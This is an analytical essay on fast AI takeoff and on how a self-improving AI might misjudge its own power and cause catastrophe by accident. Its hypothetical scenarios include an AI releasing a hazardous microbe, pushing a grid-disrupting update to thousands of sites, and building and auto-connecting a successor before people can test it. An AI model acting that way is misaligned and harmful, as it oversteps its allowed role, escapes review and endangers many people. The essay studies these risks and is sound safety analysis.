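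A loop that passes the test may later fail it. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Once AI has cut that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency has doubled and the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar limit at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

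### From months to minutes

Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training recently, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. That is roughly one every four to six weeks. A full improvement cycle may take longer, because training runs can overlap and one model may not have helped build the next.

If a cycle takes 30 days, Anthropic would have to speed it up about 10,800-fold to fit it into the marine institute's four minutes. But if people have to do even 1% of that cycle at their own speed, it can't take less than seven hours.

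Loops that don't change the model's weights are faster. In July 2026 the start-up Weco released AIDE², in which one AI agent rewrites the code of another. The Chinese technology blog 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) that the resulting agent beat a version human engineers had spent two years tuning. AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements, about one every 27 hours, the fastest pace among these loops. Ord thought this kind of loop could complete a cycle in seconds. But 虎嗅网's survey of the field, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), points out that nobody showed the improved agents were any better at making the next improvement, so the loop has not been shown to be recursive.

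The trend could still steepen a great deal. To fit a year of progress at today's rate into four minutes, the pace would have to double 17 more times. The latest doubling took about a year. If each further doubling also took a year, reaching that pace would take 17 years. If each took half as long as the one before, it would take less than a year, and the seventeenth doubling would take four minutes. Current measurements can't distinguish these two curves because they cover only one doubling. As with the growth equation, either curve would give months of warning.

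### Could a new method break the trend?

There is one fairly good test of how a new method affects the pace of AI progress. Around 2024, developers began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This important new method roughly doubled the rate of improvement but did not produce a leap, and the gain was uneven. Epoch AI also looked at four separate measures. Three sped up, and these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth showed no change, though it had little earlier data for comparison.

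Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, thinks this is the wrong kind of test. In "Foom and Doom 1" (June 2025), he argues that superintelligence will come from a type of AI nobody has built yet. He points to the human brain as evidence that a learning algorithm can work out new science and technology without a teacher. He expects language models to fall short of superintelligence because they get much of their ability from imitating text people have written, and he expects someone eventually to find an algorithm closer to the brain's. He thinks training such a system would take very little computing power by current standards, because the brain itself uses so little.

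Byrnes also expects the jump to be sudden. An AI that imitates people is useful early on, since even a poor copy of human work has some value. A system that must figure everything out for itself looks unimpressive until it is nearly able to do so, and by then most of the hard work is done. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. If he is right, the system would hardly need to improve itself recursively, so the long series of ever-faster doublings would never happen.

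This is the strongest argument for a jump without warning, but it doesn't support a jump within minutes. Thirty working years come to about 60,000 hours. A thousand copies of the system, each working at ten times human speed and dividing the labour perfectly, would need six hours to do that much work. It could take four minutes only if the gap were at the very bottom of Byrnes's range or the system were already extremely fast.

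The evidence about computing power mostly counts against his view. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have been improving by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 a year for small ones. If good ideas help mainly at large scale, a small team with a few machines has much less to find. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to huge machines because those were the machines they had. If so, the figures reflect where people have looked and are weak evidence of what an algorithm that needs little computing power could do.

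Today's AI agents also seem badly placed to make the discovery. 虎嗅网's survey cites a benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, on which most agents don't change the core learning algorithm, but a new paradigm would require changing it. The rapid progress since Byrnes wrote has come from the kind of models he expects to fall short. None of this refutes him, because there would be few signs of the algorithm he describes before someone found it. That also makes his view hard to test, and his figure of 30 person-years is a guess.

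### One project or the whole world

Byrnes is reviving Yudkowsky's side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky argued, partly by comparing humans with chimpanzees, that an AI that could redesign itself would compound changes like those that separate the two species, so a single project might leap past everyone else within weeks or even hours.

Hanson agreed that growth could become extremely fast. He pointed to earlier accelerations, such as the arrivals of farming and industry, and thought that the next one might have the world economy doubling within weeks or months. But he disputed that it would happen in one place. He thought useful knowledge consists of many small pieces that innovators buy, copy and trade, so a project that tried to do everything alone would fall behind those that shared.

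Later developments have favoured Yudkowsky's view of how machines acquire knowledge. Hanson praised Cyc, a long-running attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand, but the systems that succeeded use general learning methods on large amounts of data. Hanson has done better on how AI improvement happens. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, alongside human staff and automated tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes recursive improvement as something a whole research organisation can do without any one program rewriting its own code. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* goes further, arguing that the old picture of a single mind improving itself got the mechanism wrong.

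The evidence on sharing is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have models of similar strength on the market, which fits Hanson's view that ideas spread. But Anthropic's speed-up came from models it had not released. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details might give other developers "a roadmap". A lead measured in months is still far from one project outpacing the rest of the world in a weekend, but this kind of secrecy would let a lead grow.

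### Gradual or abrupt

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that progress will be gradual, and he debated this with Yudkowsky in conversations published in late 2021. His main argument is that, because people are competing, someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one that can transform the world. The slightly worse AI will already be valuable enough for people to use it and spend heavily on improving it. He argues that large jumps occur mostly where few people were trying. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

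Yudkowsky replied that AI might have very little visible effect on the economy beforehand. Regulation and habit slow the adoption of new tools, and an AI could become good enough to improve AI without first spending years running farms and hospitals. He also still thought that an AI could gain abilities abruptly once the last missing piece was in place.

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave different probabilities for one forecast, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard, each solving five of the six problems. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but only by a factor of about two, since both had thought it unlikely. The progress was also not very abrupt, because a Google DeepMind system had come within a point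 of gold the year before.

Christiano's account broadly fits events better. Weaker systems came first, and companies made money from them. AI did a growing share of the research by assisting people and working under supervision before any system could work alone. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that automated research was unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event, and METR's findings in November support this prediction so far.

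His economic prediction looks less likely to hold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also show how research could accelerate sharply while economic output barely moves. Skill at improving algorithms feeds back into itself, but the skills that raise output may not. In that case the four-year doubling might not come first, which is what Yudkowsky expected. The laboratory's own test scores would still show the acceleration, but people watching the economy would not see it coming.

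## Why would a very capable system misjudge its own power?

A fast-improving system's growth would show up in a laboratory's test scores, which the system could also read. The accident can happen only if the system still acts on an old estimate of its abilities. It could misjudge how large an effect it can have or how well it can direct that effect.

### Power and control

Power is how large an effect a system can have, and control is how closely the effect matches what the system intended. A system underestimates its power if it causes a larger effect than it expected, and overestimates its control if it causes a different effect from the one it intended.

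The marine institute's system underestimates its power when it expects the new microbe to die overnight like all the others. Suppose instead that it knows the microbe is hardy, but releases it because it has added a gene that kills the microbe outside the pond. The gene mutates within hours and the microbe escapes. The plankton die in both cases, but in the second the system judged its power correctly and overestimated its control over the microbe.

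The two errors often occur together because designers build a safeguard to withstand a certain amount of power. A coarse filter on the pond's drain is good enough if nothing in the pond lives longer than a day. If the system underestimates how long its microbe will live, it will also trust the filter too much. This is the strict form of the scenario. A system whose only error is trusting a faulty gene could cause the same disaster without any sudden jump in ability.

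A wrong estimate causes an accident only if the right one would have led to a different decision. Suppose the institute lets the system release any design whose chance of surviving the night is below 1%, and the system's estimate is 0.1%. If the true chance were three times as high, the rule would still allow the release. A correct estimate would have stopped the release only if the true chance were at least ten times the system's estimate.

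### How a self-model falls behind

The system could have reached its estimate of one in a thousand by a reasonable method. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If the system has released 998 designs in two years and all have died, the rule gives the next design a (0 + 1)/(998 + 2), or one in a thousand, chance of surviving. That was a good estimate for the system as it was when it made those designs, but it had become much more skilful by the time it made the 999th.

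An estimate based on a long record also changes slowly. If the 999th microbe survives and the system just adds this result to the rest, its estimate of the chance of survival rises only to 0.2%. Ten microbes in a row would have to survive before the estimate passed 1%.

However, this happens only if the system treats the old record as fully relevant. Suppose it assigns a 2% chance that the record no longer applies, and an even chance that a new design would survive in that case. Its estimate rises to 1.1%, which is enough to stop the release. A system that has just rewritten its own learning procedure has an obvious reason to doubt the record at least that much. So the accident requires the system's forecasts about microbes to take no account of its own improvement. This could happen if a separate program makes the forecasts, or if the system treats the improvement as a saving in computing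 time, unrelated to biology.

A system is more likely to misjudge its own power when it lacks experience. Forecasters become well calibrated by making predictions and seeing how they turn out. In four minutes, a fast system can check thousands of predictions about its code but none about the pond, where each test takes a night. Its estimate of what it can do with microbes could therefore be badly out of date even if its estimate of what it can do with code is current.

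The system may also lack the concepts it needs. Its file has an entry for whether a microbe survives the night, but if it has no entry for a microbe that changes the ocean's food supply, the system won't estimate the probability of that outcome at all. The old version could sensibly leave this out, since nothing it made could have had such an effect. Greater intelligence should help the new version think of the possibility, but only if it looks beyond the existing entries.

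### The incompetence gap

The pseudonymous blogger juggins argued in "Superintelligent AI will make mistakes" (January 2025) that greater ability does not eliminate errors. juggins first distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something, and holds that know-how is what matters in intelligence, because facts have no consequences until they guide an action.

People learn how to do things largely by trying and failing. Facts can reduce the number of failures, but most of those facts come from records of earlier attempts, and a system that attempts something radically new has no such records. There is always a harder problem, so a system at any level can attempt more than it can do reliably. This difference is the "incompetence gap". As a system improves, the gap moves to more powerful actions. For a superintelligence, it might include experiments in advanced physics, where one failure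 could kill everyone.

The argument is more about control than power. A system could know exactly where its reliable abilities end and still fail when it goes past that point. But juggins suggests that an AI that knew it had become capable of destroying itself might grow cautious and refuse some requests. The accident therefore also requires the outdated self-model, which leads the system to mistake an action beyond its reliable abilities for a routine one.

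The claim that new skills require failure is too strong as a general rule. One commenter replied that existing data contain much unused know-how, so a system might work out how to do something nobody has done. Engineers sometimes get a new design right the first time by calculation. But juggins's argument still holds if some powerful actions can't be worked out this way, and biology seems a likely place to find them because much there depends on unmeasured details.

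Another commenter pointed out that people also make mistakes, such as the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet would easily beat chimpanzees in a conflict. This is a good reply to anyone who expects errors to make a hostile AI harmless. It doesn't address accidental destruction, because Wiles had time to repair his proof and an AI that had destroyed the world could not undo its mistake. In reply to the commenter who raised the unused know-how, juggins wrote that a superintelligence could kill people if it wanted to, but the fear was that it would do so by accident.

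### Could simulation remove the mistakes?

A third commenter expected mistakes to almost disappear above a certain level of superintelligence, because the system could simulate an action before taking it. If a simulation consists of millions of identical objects that follow the same rules, it may have a million times fewer numbers to estimate than a model that describes every part separately. It therefore needs far less data and works better in new situations. The system could use a simulation of atoms to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, then do the same for cells, people and the whole world.

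This saving is real for the laws of nature, since a system that understands one water molecule understands them all. But a forecast also needs a starting state, and identical molecules can be in different places. The marine system could not work out from the laws of physics alone that its drain has a broken grating. Errors in the starting state can also grow. If an error doubles every day, a measurement accurate to one part in a million becomes useless after about 20 days, and a measurement ten times as accurate adds only about three more days.

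Each step to a model that needs less computation also leaves something out. There are four such steps from a model of atoms to a model of the world. If each step has a 95% chance of keeping the detail that matters, the chance that all four keep it is only about 81%.

To avoid the accident, a system only has to see that a disaster is possible, and a rough simulation of an escaped microbe might be enough to show this. But simulations take time and computing power, so the system must use its self-model to choose which actions to simulate. A system that has watched 998 microbes die harmlessly has little reason to simulate the ocean before releasing the next one. Simulation therefore protects least against actions that the system wrongly considers routine.

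The commenter allowed one exception, which is that a superintelligence can't simulate one smarter than itself, because running the simulation would amount to building it. But in recursive self-improvement, each version builds a smarter one. If the new version inherits its predecessor's forecasts, it starts with estimates of its abilities from a system that could not fully predict them.

### Do current models know what they can do?

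Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents, can predict their own success. They asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

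The second experiment tested whether experience helps. Each model received nine contract offers in a row, which paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made money, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even after repeated failures, every model estimated its average chance of success at above 50%.

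In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT 4o became much less overconfident. A model's beliefs about its own ability can therefore remain far from what the evidence in front of it supports. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions in the contract experiment were roughly rational given their estimates. The marine system makes the same kind of mistake when it applies a sensible rule to a wrong number.

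These were mostly 2025 models, and the first two experiments switched off their hidden reasoning, but later work found the same bias. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. The agents' estimates were best calibrated when they were asked to look for bugs in their work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with a much stronger one, GLM-5.2, on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Each model saw only the task description before giving its estimate.

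| Model | Success, easier set | Overestimate | Success, harder set | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2, the strongest model, was the least overconfident, but it also had the least room for overconfidence. It failed 27% of the time on the easier set, so it could have overestimated its success rate by at most 27 points, and it overestimated by about half of that. Tmax-9B also overestimated by about half of its possible maximum. GLM-5.2's smaller error is therefore only weak evidence that it is better at judging its own ability.

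In these results, today's models are too optimistic about succeeding, whereas the marine system gives its microbe too little chance of surviving. This difference is weaker evidence against the scenario than it first appears, because a system can be overconfident about success and still underestimate its power. It could be too sure that its microbe will absorb carbon dioxide, for example, and have no idea how far the microbe could spread. The experiments measure whether a model completes an assigned task, not how large its unintended effects could be.

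A model that overestimates itself could also start underestimating itself after a sudden jump in ability. Qwen3.5-9B predicted about 80% success on the easier set, 38 points above its actual rate. If an upgrade raised that rate to 95% and its predictions stayed the same, it would underestimate itself by 15 points. Whether a model's estimate changes when its abilities do therefore matters more than whether it is too confident today.

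### Models underestimate their speed

Current models do tend to underestimate one ability, their speed at completing tasks. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they would take over each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs with no time limit. The forecast was too long for 83% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 63% with Fable 5.1. On average, Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time, and the other two agents' were 1.3 to 1.4 times the actual time.

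The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median actual time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Each model's forecasts seem to describe a typical AI agent rather than the model itself. They weren't just estimates of human times, because in a preliminary study Sol and an earlier version of Fable predicted that a skilled professional would take three to four times as long as they would.

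Older models made larger errors. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's median estimate of task duration was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses had no clear relation to the true times. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was quicker, GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task only twice.

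Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from text how long people take, but have no access to their own speed, which depends on things like hardware and network delays. An operator can make a model several times faster by moving it to better machines without changing its weights, so nothing inside the model records the change. In this small but real case, a system gains an ability while its self-model stays the same.

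The gain is modest and easy to measure. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished task had taken, Sol was typically off by only 7% when it could see timestamps and similar clues, but by a factor of more than five when it couldn't. The agents seem to judge time from records, so giving them a clock largely solves the problem. A threefold error about speed is also very different from a mistaken belief that one's microbes can't survive, and would not by itself exceed the tenfold margin in the institute's rule.

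### Does the self-description change when the model does?

Felix Binder and colleagues began much of the current work on whether models can predict their own behaviour in "Looking Inward" (2024). They trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggested that it had some private access to its own tendencies. It still predicted itself well after they deliberately changed its behaviour. But the method worked only on simple tasks.

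*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models might differ in their training data or in how they learn. Its own test, which used no extra training, compared models' answers about words and sentences with the probabilities the models gave them. It found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity between models would explain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models predict it, because it can use its own learned concepts, but denies that this shows the model is aware of its own processing.

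To prevent the accident, the system's estimate of its abilities must change when they do, whether the estimate comes from looking inward or from reading a log. Some evidence suggests that this can happen without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers with particular made-up labels. When asked what its first word would probably be, the model tended to name the right label, although nobody had trained it to answer that question. This evidence is limited because the test allowed only the 50 labels as answers, and the training may have made the right label more likely in reply to any question.

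*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence that, in some cases, models' descriptions of themselves changed when fine-tuning changed their behaviour. Models fine-tuned to take more or fewer risks could describe their new attitude to risk, and models fine-tuned into harmful behaviour rated themselves as more harmful.

The largest recent test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), is less encouraging. It measured how 12 model set-ups behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often each abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The models' answers about "capable AI agents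 in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and the average of what other models said about themselves did better, at 0.35.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when models describe themselves, they describe a general picture of AI assistants learned from text. Such text is mostly about earlier systems, so a model that relied on it after a sudden jump in ability would be describing its weaker predecessors. The study offers little direct evidence about ability, though. Its only test of ability was whether models could predict which school and university subjects they would do well in. Models mostly do worse in the same subjects, so each had almost nothing distinctive about itself to predict.

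Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the particular predictions they had practised, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Further rounds of training could cause the same problem by changing the behaviour again. Of all the results, this is the closest to the outdated self-model in the scenario, although it concerns habits rather than power and the changes were small.

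*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a more direct method. The researchers train an adapter, a small add-on, on many altered versions of one model and descriptions of what changed in each. They then attach it to a newly altered version and ask that version how its behaviour has changed. This might help a model keep track of moderate changes, but it would be least reliable in the case that matters here, a jump unlike any of the adapter's training examples.

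### What an introspection threshold would require

Zhang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that could rule out the accident. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can introspect, meaning it has a complete description of itself and can simulate its own operation. They call this requirement the introspection threshold. A system that understands itself that well seems unlikely to misjudge its power.

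The idea of a complexity threshold comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that a machine below the threshold can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build machines that are equally or more complex. In his design for a self-copying machine, the machine carries a blueprint of itself, which it follows to build its offspring and copies so that the offspring has one too.

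Zhang and colleagues put this into mathematics with Kleene's second recursion theorem. Let φ_e be the function that program e computes, and let f be any procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that some program e satisfies

φ_e = φ_f(e)

This means that e behaves exactly like the program that f would make from e's own code. If f simulates a program for T steps, then e simulates itself for T steps. Zhang and colleagues then add steps that score the simulated run and edit the code in response, so the theorem gives a program that simulates itself, scores the run and writes a revised version of itself.

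A program of this kind can provably reach any other program through a finite series of edits, including edits to its own editing method. A partial converse also holds, since a finite, self-contained program that can change itself in any direction must contain a description of its whole self and a way to read it. There is also a proof that no general method can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. A system may therefore have to test a new version, not just read its code, to learn how much better it is.

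These proofs assume that the scoring and editing steps always finish, and that the simulation stops after a set number of steps. They don't show that the edits make the system more capable. Whether they do depends on how the system scores and edits. The claim that lasting self-improvement requires introspection is still a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that today's models have only "quasi-introspection", and cite one test in which models' awareness of their own capabilities was the weakest of four kinds of self-knowledge.

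The accident could happen even if the conjecture is true. The threshold applies to systems that can change any part of themselves and keep improving indefinitely. A system without a complete description of itself might still become dangerous after one large gain, made by changing its scaffold or removing a forgotten limit. Zhang and colleagues mention an existing system, the Gödel Agent, that rewrites the code around its language model but not the model itself.

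A complete self-description also contains no information about the outside world. The marine system could simulate itself perfectly and predict every letter of the DNA it was about to design, yet still not know whether the microbe would survive in the sea. It could, however, give the same design problem to its old and new versions and compare the answers. If the new microbe looked much hardier, the system would have good reason to doubt that a record made up entirely of its predecessor's failures showed what it could now do.

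## How could an action with a harmless aim destroy the world?

A system that misjudges its own power is dangerous only if some action it can take could do enormous harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides a sudden loss of control into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The AI does not have to intend the consequence, as long as it is competent enough to carry out a plan that leads to it. In the paper's example, taken from a work of fiction, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity dies out. An accident needs a fuller explanation, because nothing directs the event towards that consequence.

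### Disaster, collapse and extinction

Some people who talk about AI "doom" mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires separate evidence for each. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for a lesser disaster, one that harms roughly 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, and from which humanity eventually recovers. They add in a footnote that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely improbable.

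The marine institute's microbe would cause a local disaster if it killed everything in one bay. If it emptied the world's fisheries, famine could kill hundreds of millions of people, but civilisation might still recover. Extinction would require far more deaths. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND Corporation, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the disease would have to kill 99.99995%.

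The accidental scenario covers collapse as well as extinction, so an argument that extinction is nearly impossible leaves much of it standing.

### Growing in minutes, doing damage in years

The marine system became far more capable in four minutes, but the damage can spread only as fast as whatever carries it. A command can travel through a cable to the other side of the world in about a tenth of a second. A pressure wave travelling through the air at the speed of sound would take about 16 hours to get there, and a microbe drifting 10 kilometres a day would need five and a half years.

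A fast take-off removes the chance to intervene before the action, though it doesn't shorten any of these times. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares the interval between important changes in an AI with the time people need to assess them and respond. If the system changes every four minutes and a safety review takes a week, the reviewers will always be studying a version that no longer exists. After the action, people have to stop the damage before it gets beyond their control, which may happen years before the worst of it.

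Fast growth also leaves no time to build anything. In four minutes a system can't build a factory or even order a part, so it has to use equipment that someone has already connected to it. The table gives rough guesses for four ways an action with a harmless aim could destroy the world.

| Route | What the system must do | Equipment it needs | Time until nobody can stop it | Time until the worst harm | Last good chance to stop it |
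|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical experiment | Create conditions that nobody has tested | A powerful experimental machine | Seconds or less | Seconds to days | Before the experiment starts |
| Self-spreading process | Make something that copies itself outside the laboratory | An automated laboratory and a way out | Hours to weeks | Months to decades | While it is still in one place |
| Disrupted infrastructure | Change many connected machines at once | Access to widely used control software | Seconds for the first failure | Days to months | During repairs, if fallbacks work |
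| Flawed successor | Build a working AI with a wrong aim | Computing power | Minutes to months | Depends on what the successor does | Before it gets outside access |

### An experiment with unforeseen physical effects

An AI that runs a physics laboratory might want to test a theory of matter. After its sudden improvement, it could use the equipment to create conditions that nobody has created before, yet classify the test as routine. If the experiment started a reaction that spread through ordinary matter, no one could stop it. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Of the four routes, only this one might physically destroy the world in less than a day.

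It is also the most speculative, because nobody knows of a reaction that would behave like this. Cosmic rays have struck the atmosphere for billions of years, some with collision energies higher than any accelerator has reached, so an experiment that only repeats those collisions is probably safe. This evidence is less reassuring about conditions that nature doesn't produce, although laboratories already cool matter below any temperature known in nature, and nothing terrible has happened.

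In the physics laboratory, the limit that Benthall places on self-modification is part of the danger. The system might use calculation to design a much more powerful experiment without any measurements of what happens under the new conditions. The limit is a reason not to worry, as Benthall took it to be, only if it restricts the system's power to act as much as its ability to predict.

### A process that spreads by itself

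The marine microbe has to do three difficult things: copy itself using materials it finds in the sea, survive among competitors, and damage something many other species need.

If one gram of the microbe escapes and doubles every day, it reaches a kilogram in 10 days, a tonne in 20 and a billion tonnes in 50. If the institute's staff can detect a kilogram and can still kill anything up to a tonne, they have about ten days to act, or ten hours if the microbe doubles every hour. The speed of the AI's improvement doesn't affect how long they have, so a four-minute take-off could be followed by a slow accident that people have time to contain.

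A real microbe would not keep doubling at a constant rate, because nutrients would run short and viruses and predators would attack it. Its competitors have also had billions of years to adapt to the ocean, and a microbe that can survive a night in a pond is still far from beating them. These are good reasons to expect most escaped designs to die out. They are weaker if the designer has just become much better at biology than anyone before it, since it might find combinations of traits that evolution never reached.

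A computer program can spread much faster than a microbe, as the Morris worm did in 1988. But a program can harm people physically only through the machines it reaches.

### Failure of the systems people depend on

This route needs less special equipment than the first two. Suppose the marine system lowers the institute's electricity bill by changing when its pumps run. The change would work at any site with the same control software, so the system shares it through the manufacturer's update service. In its self-model, it is still a minor laboratory tool whose suggestions engineers usually ignore. But it has improved, and its update is so good that thousands of sites install it automatically. Their pumps all start in the same second, and the electricity grid fails.

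*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes two ways in which such a failure can grow. In a common-mode failure, several services fail because they share a weakness, as the pumps do. In propagation, one failure causes another, as when the blackout shuts down the telephone network. In a simple model of propagation, each failure causes R others on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures in total. This total rises steeply as R approaches 1, from two when R is 0.5 to ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. If R is above 1, the failures can keep multiplying until nothing is left to fail. Feedback can raise R during the crisis, because repair crews without telephones work more slowly, which keeps the telephones out of service for longer.

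The power could go out within seconds, but most deaths would come later, as hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries stopped. People would have days or weeks to restore services or run them by hand. Switching off the AI would not help much, because it would no longer be causing the failures.

The damage also tends to stop on its own. A network that is already down can't go down again, and people differ greatly in how much they depend on it. A cascade that destroyed the knowledge and equipment needed for repairs could cause a collapse, but a farming village with its own well might survive. Such a cascade also doesn't require a superintelligence. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant that AI accidents could kill millions of people, for example if AI controlled nuclear strikes, but they think flawed and not very intelligent systems are more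 likely to cause them.

### A flawed successor

A system could also cause a disaster by building another AI badly. Suppose the marine system writes a more capable assistant to remove carbon dioxide from seawater. The marine system leaves out the condition that ocean life must survive, because none of its own designs was ever strong enough to threaten ocean life. The assistant's aim sounds harmless, but it gives the assistant no reason to stop if removing the carbon dioxide starts to kill ocean life.

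The literature has many versions of this story. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) recounts one attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a computer to do it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) states the general idea as the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will end in human extinction. This hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation and doesn't specify how much optimisation would be enough, so we can't use it to judge whether a successor built in four minutes would come anywhere near that limit.

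A small mistake in the aim need not be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proves this for a simple case. Let H(π) be the value of a plan π by the intended standard and S(π) its value by the standard that the successor actually uses. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any available plan. If π_S is the plan that the successor likes best and π_H is the plan that is really best, then

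H(π_H) ≤ S(π_H) + ε ≤ S(π_S) + ε ≤ H(π_S) + 2ε

The successor's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best plan. If the error is at most 3 points on a 100-point scale, the choice is at most 6 points worse than the best plan.

A sudden jump in capability can break the proof's assumption that the two standards agree about any plan. The marine system could check that they agree about every plan its old version could carry out. But a more capable successor could carry out new plans, such as replacing the ocean's plankton, and the error on those could be 90 points. The proof also assumes that the intended standard gives proper weight to severe outcomes.

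This route is only partly accidental. The first system makes an honest mistake, but if the successor foresees the harm and goes ahead, it is knowingly indifferent. People could still prevent the harm by testing the successor before connecting it to a laboratory or the internet, unless the first system connects it automatically within those four minutes.

### The well-meaning risk-taker

All these accidents depend on a bad estimate, but a system with an accurate model of itself could also destroy the world by accident if it knowingly took a small risk and was unlucky. Skiers don't want to die, but they accept a slightly higher chance of it because they think a day on the slopes is worth the risk. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish might make the same choice about a powerful new medicine or a method of cooling the climate that had a tiny chance of killing everyone, and thoughtful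 people might agree with it.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes a different danger, in which a well-meaning superintelligence does harm because it doesn't understand human values such as freedom and autonomy. The risk-taker could understand those values perfectly and still destroy the world by accident.

But unlike skiers, who mostly risk their own lives, the system would be risking everyone's. It might also take such risks far more often. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and the system takes a thousand such actions a day, the chance of extinction within a year is about 31%.

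One rule for how cautious the system should be is that it should act whenever the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected loss. With eight billion people alive, an action that saves 100 lives breaks even if it has a one in 80 million chance of killing everyone. A system that took a thousand of these break-even actions a day would have a roughly even chance of causing extinction within 150 years. Many people would object to that gamble, even though the rule allows it and the system would save more than five billion lives in that time if it didn't cause extinction.

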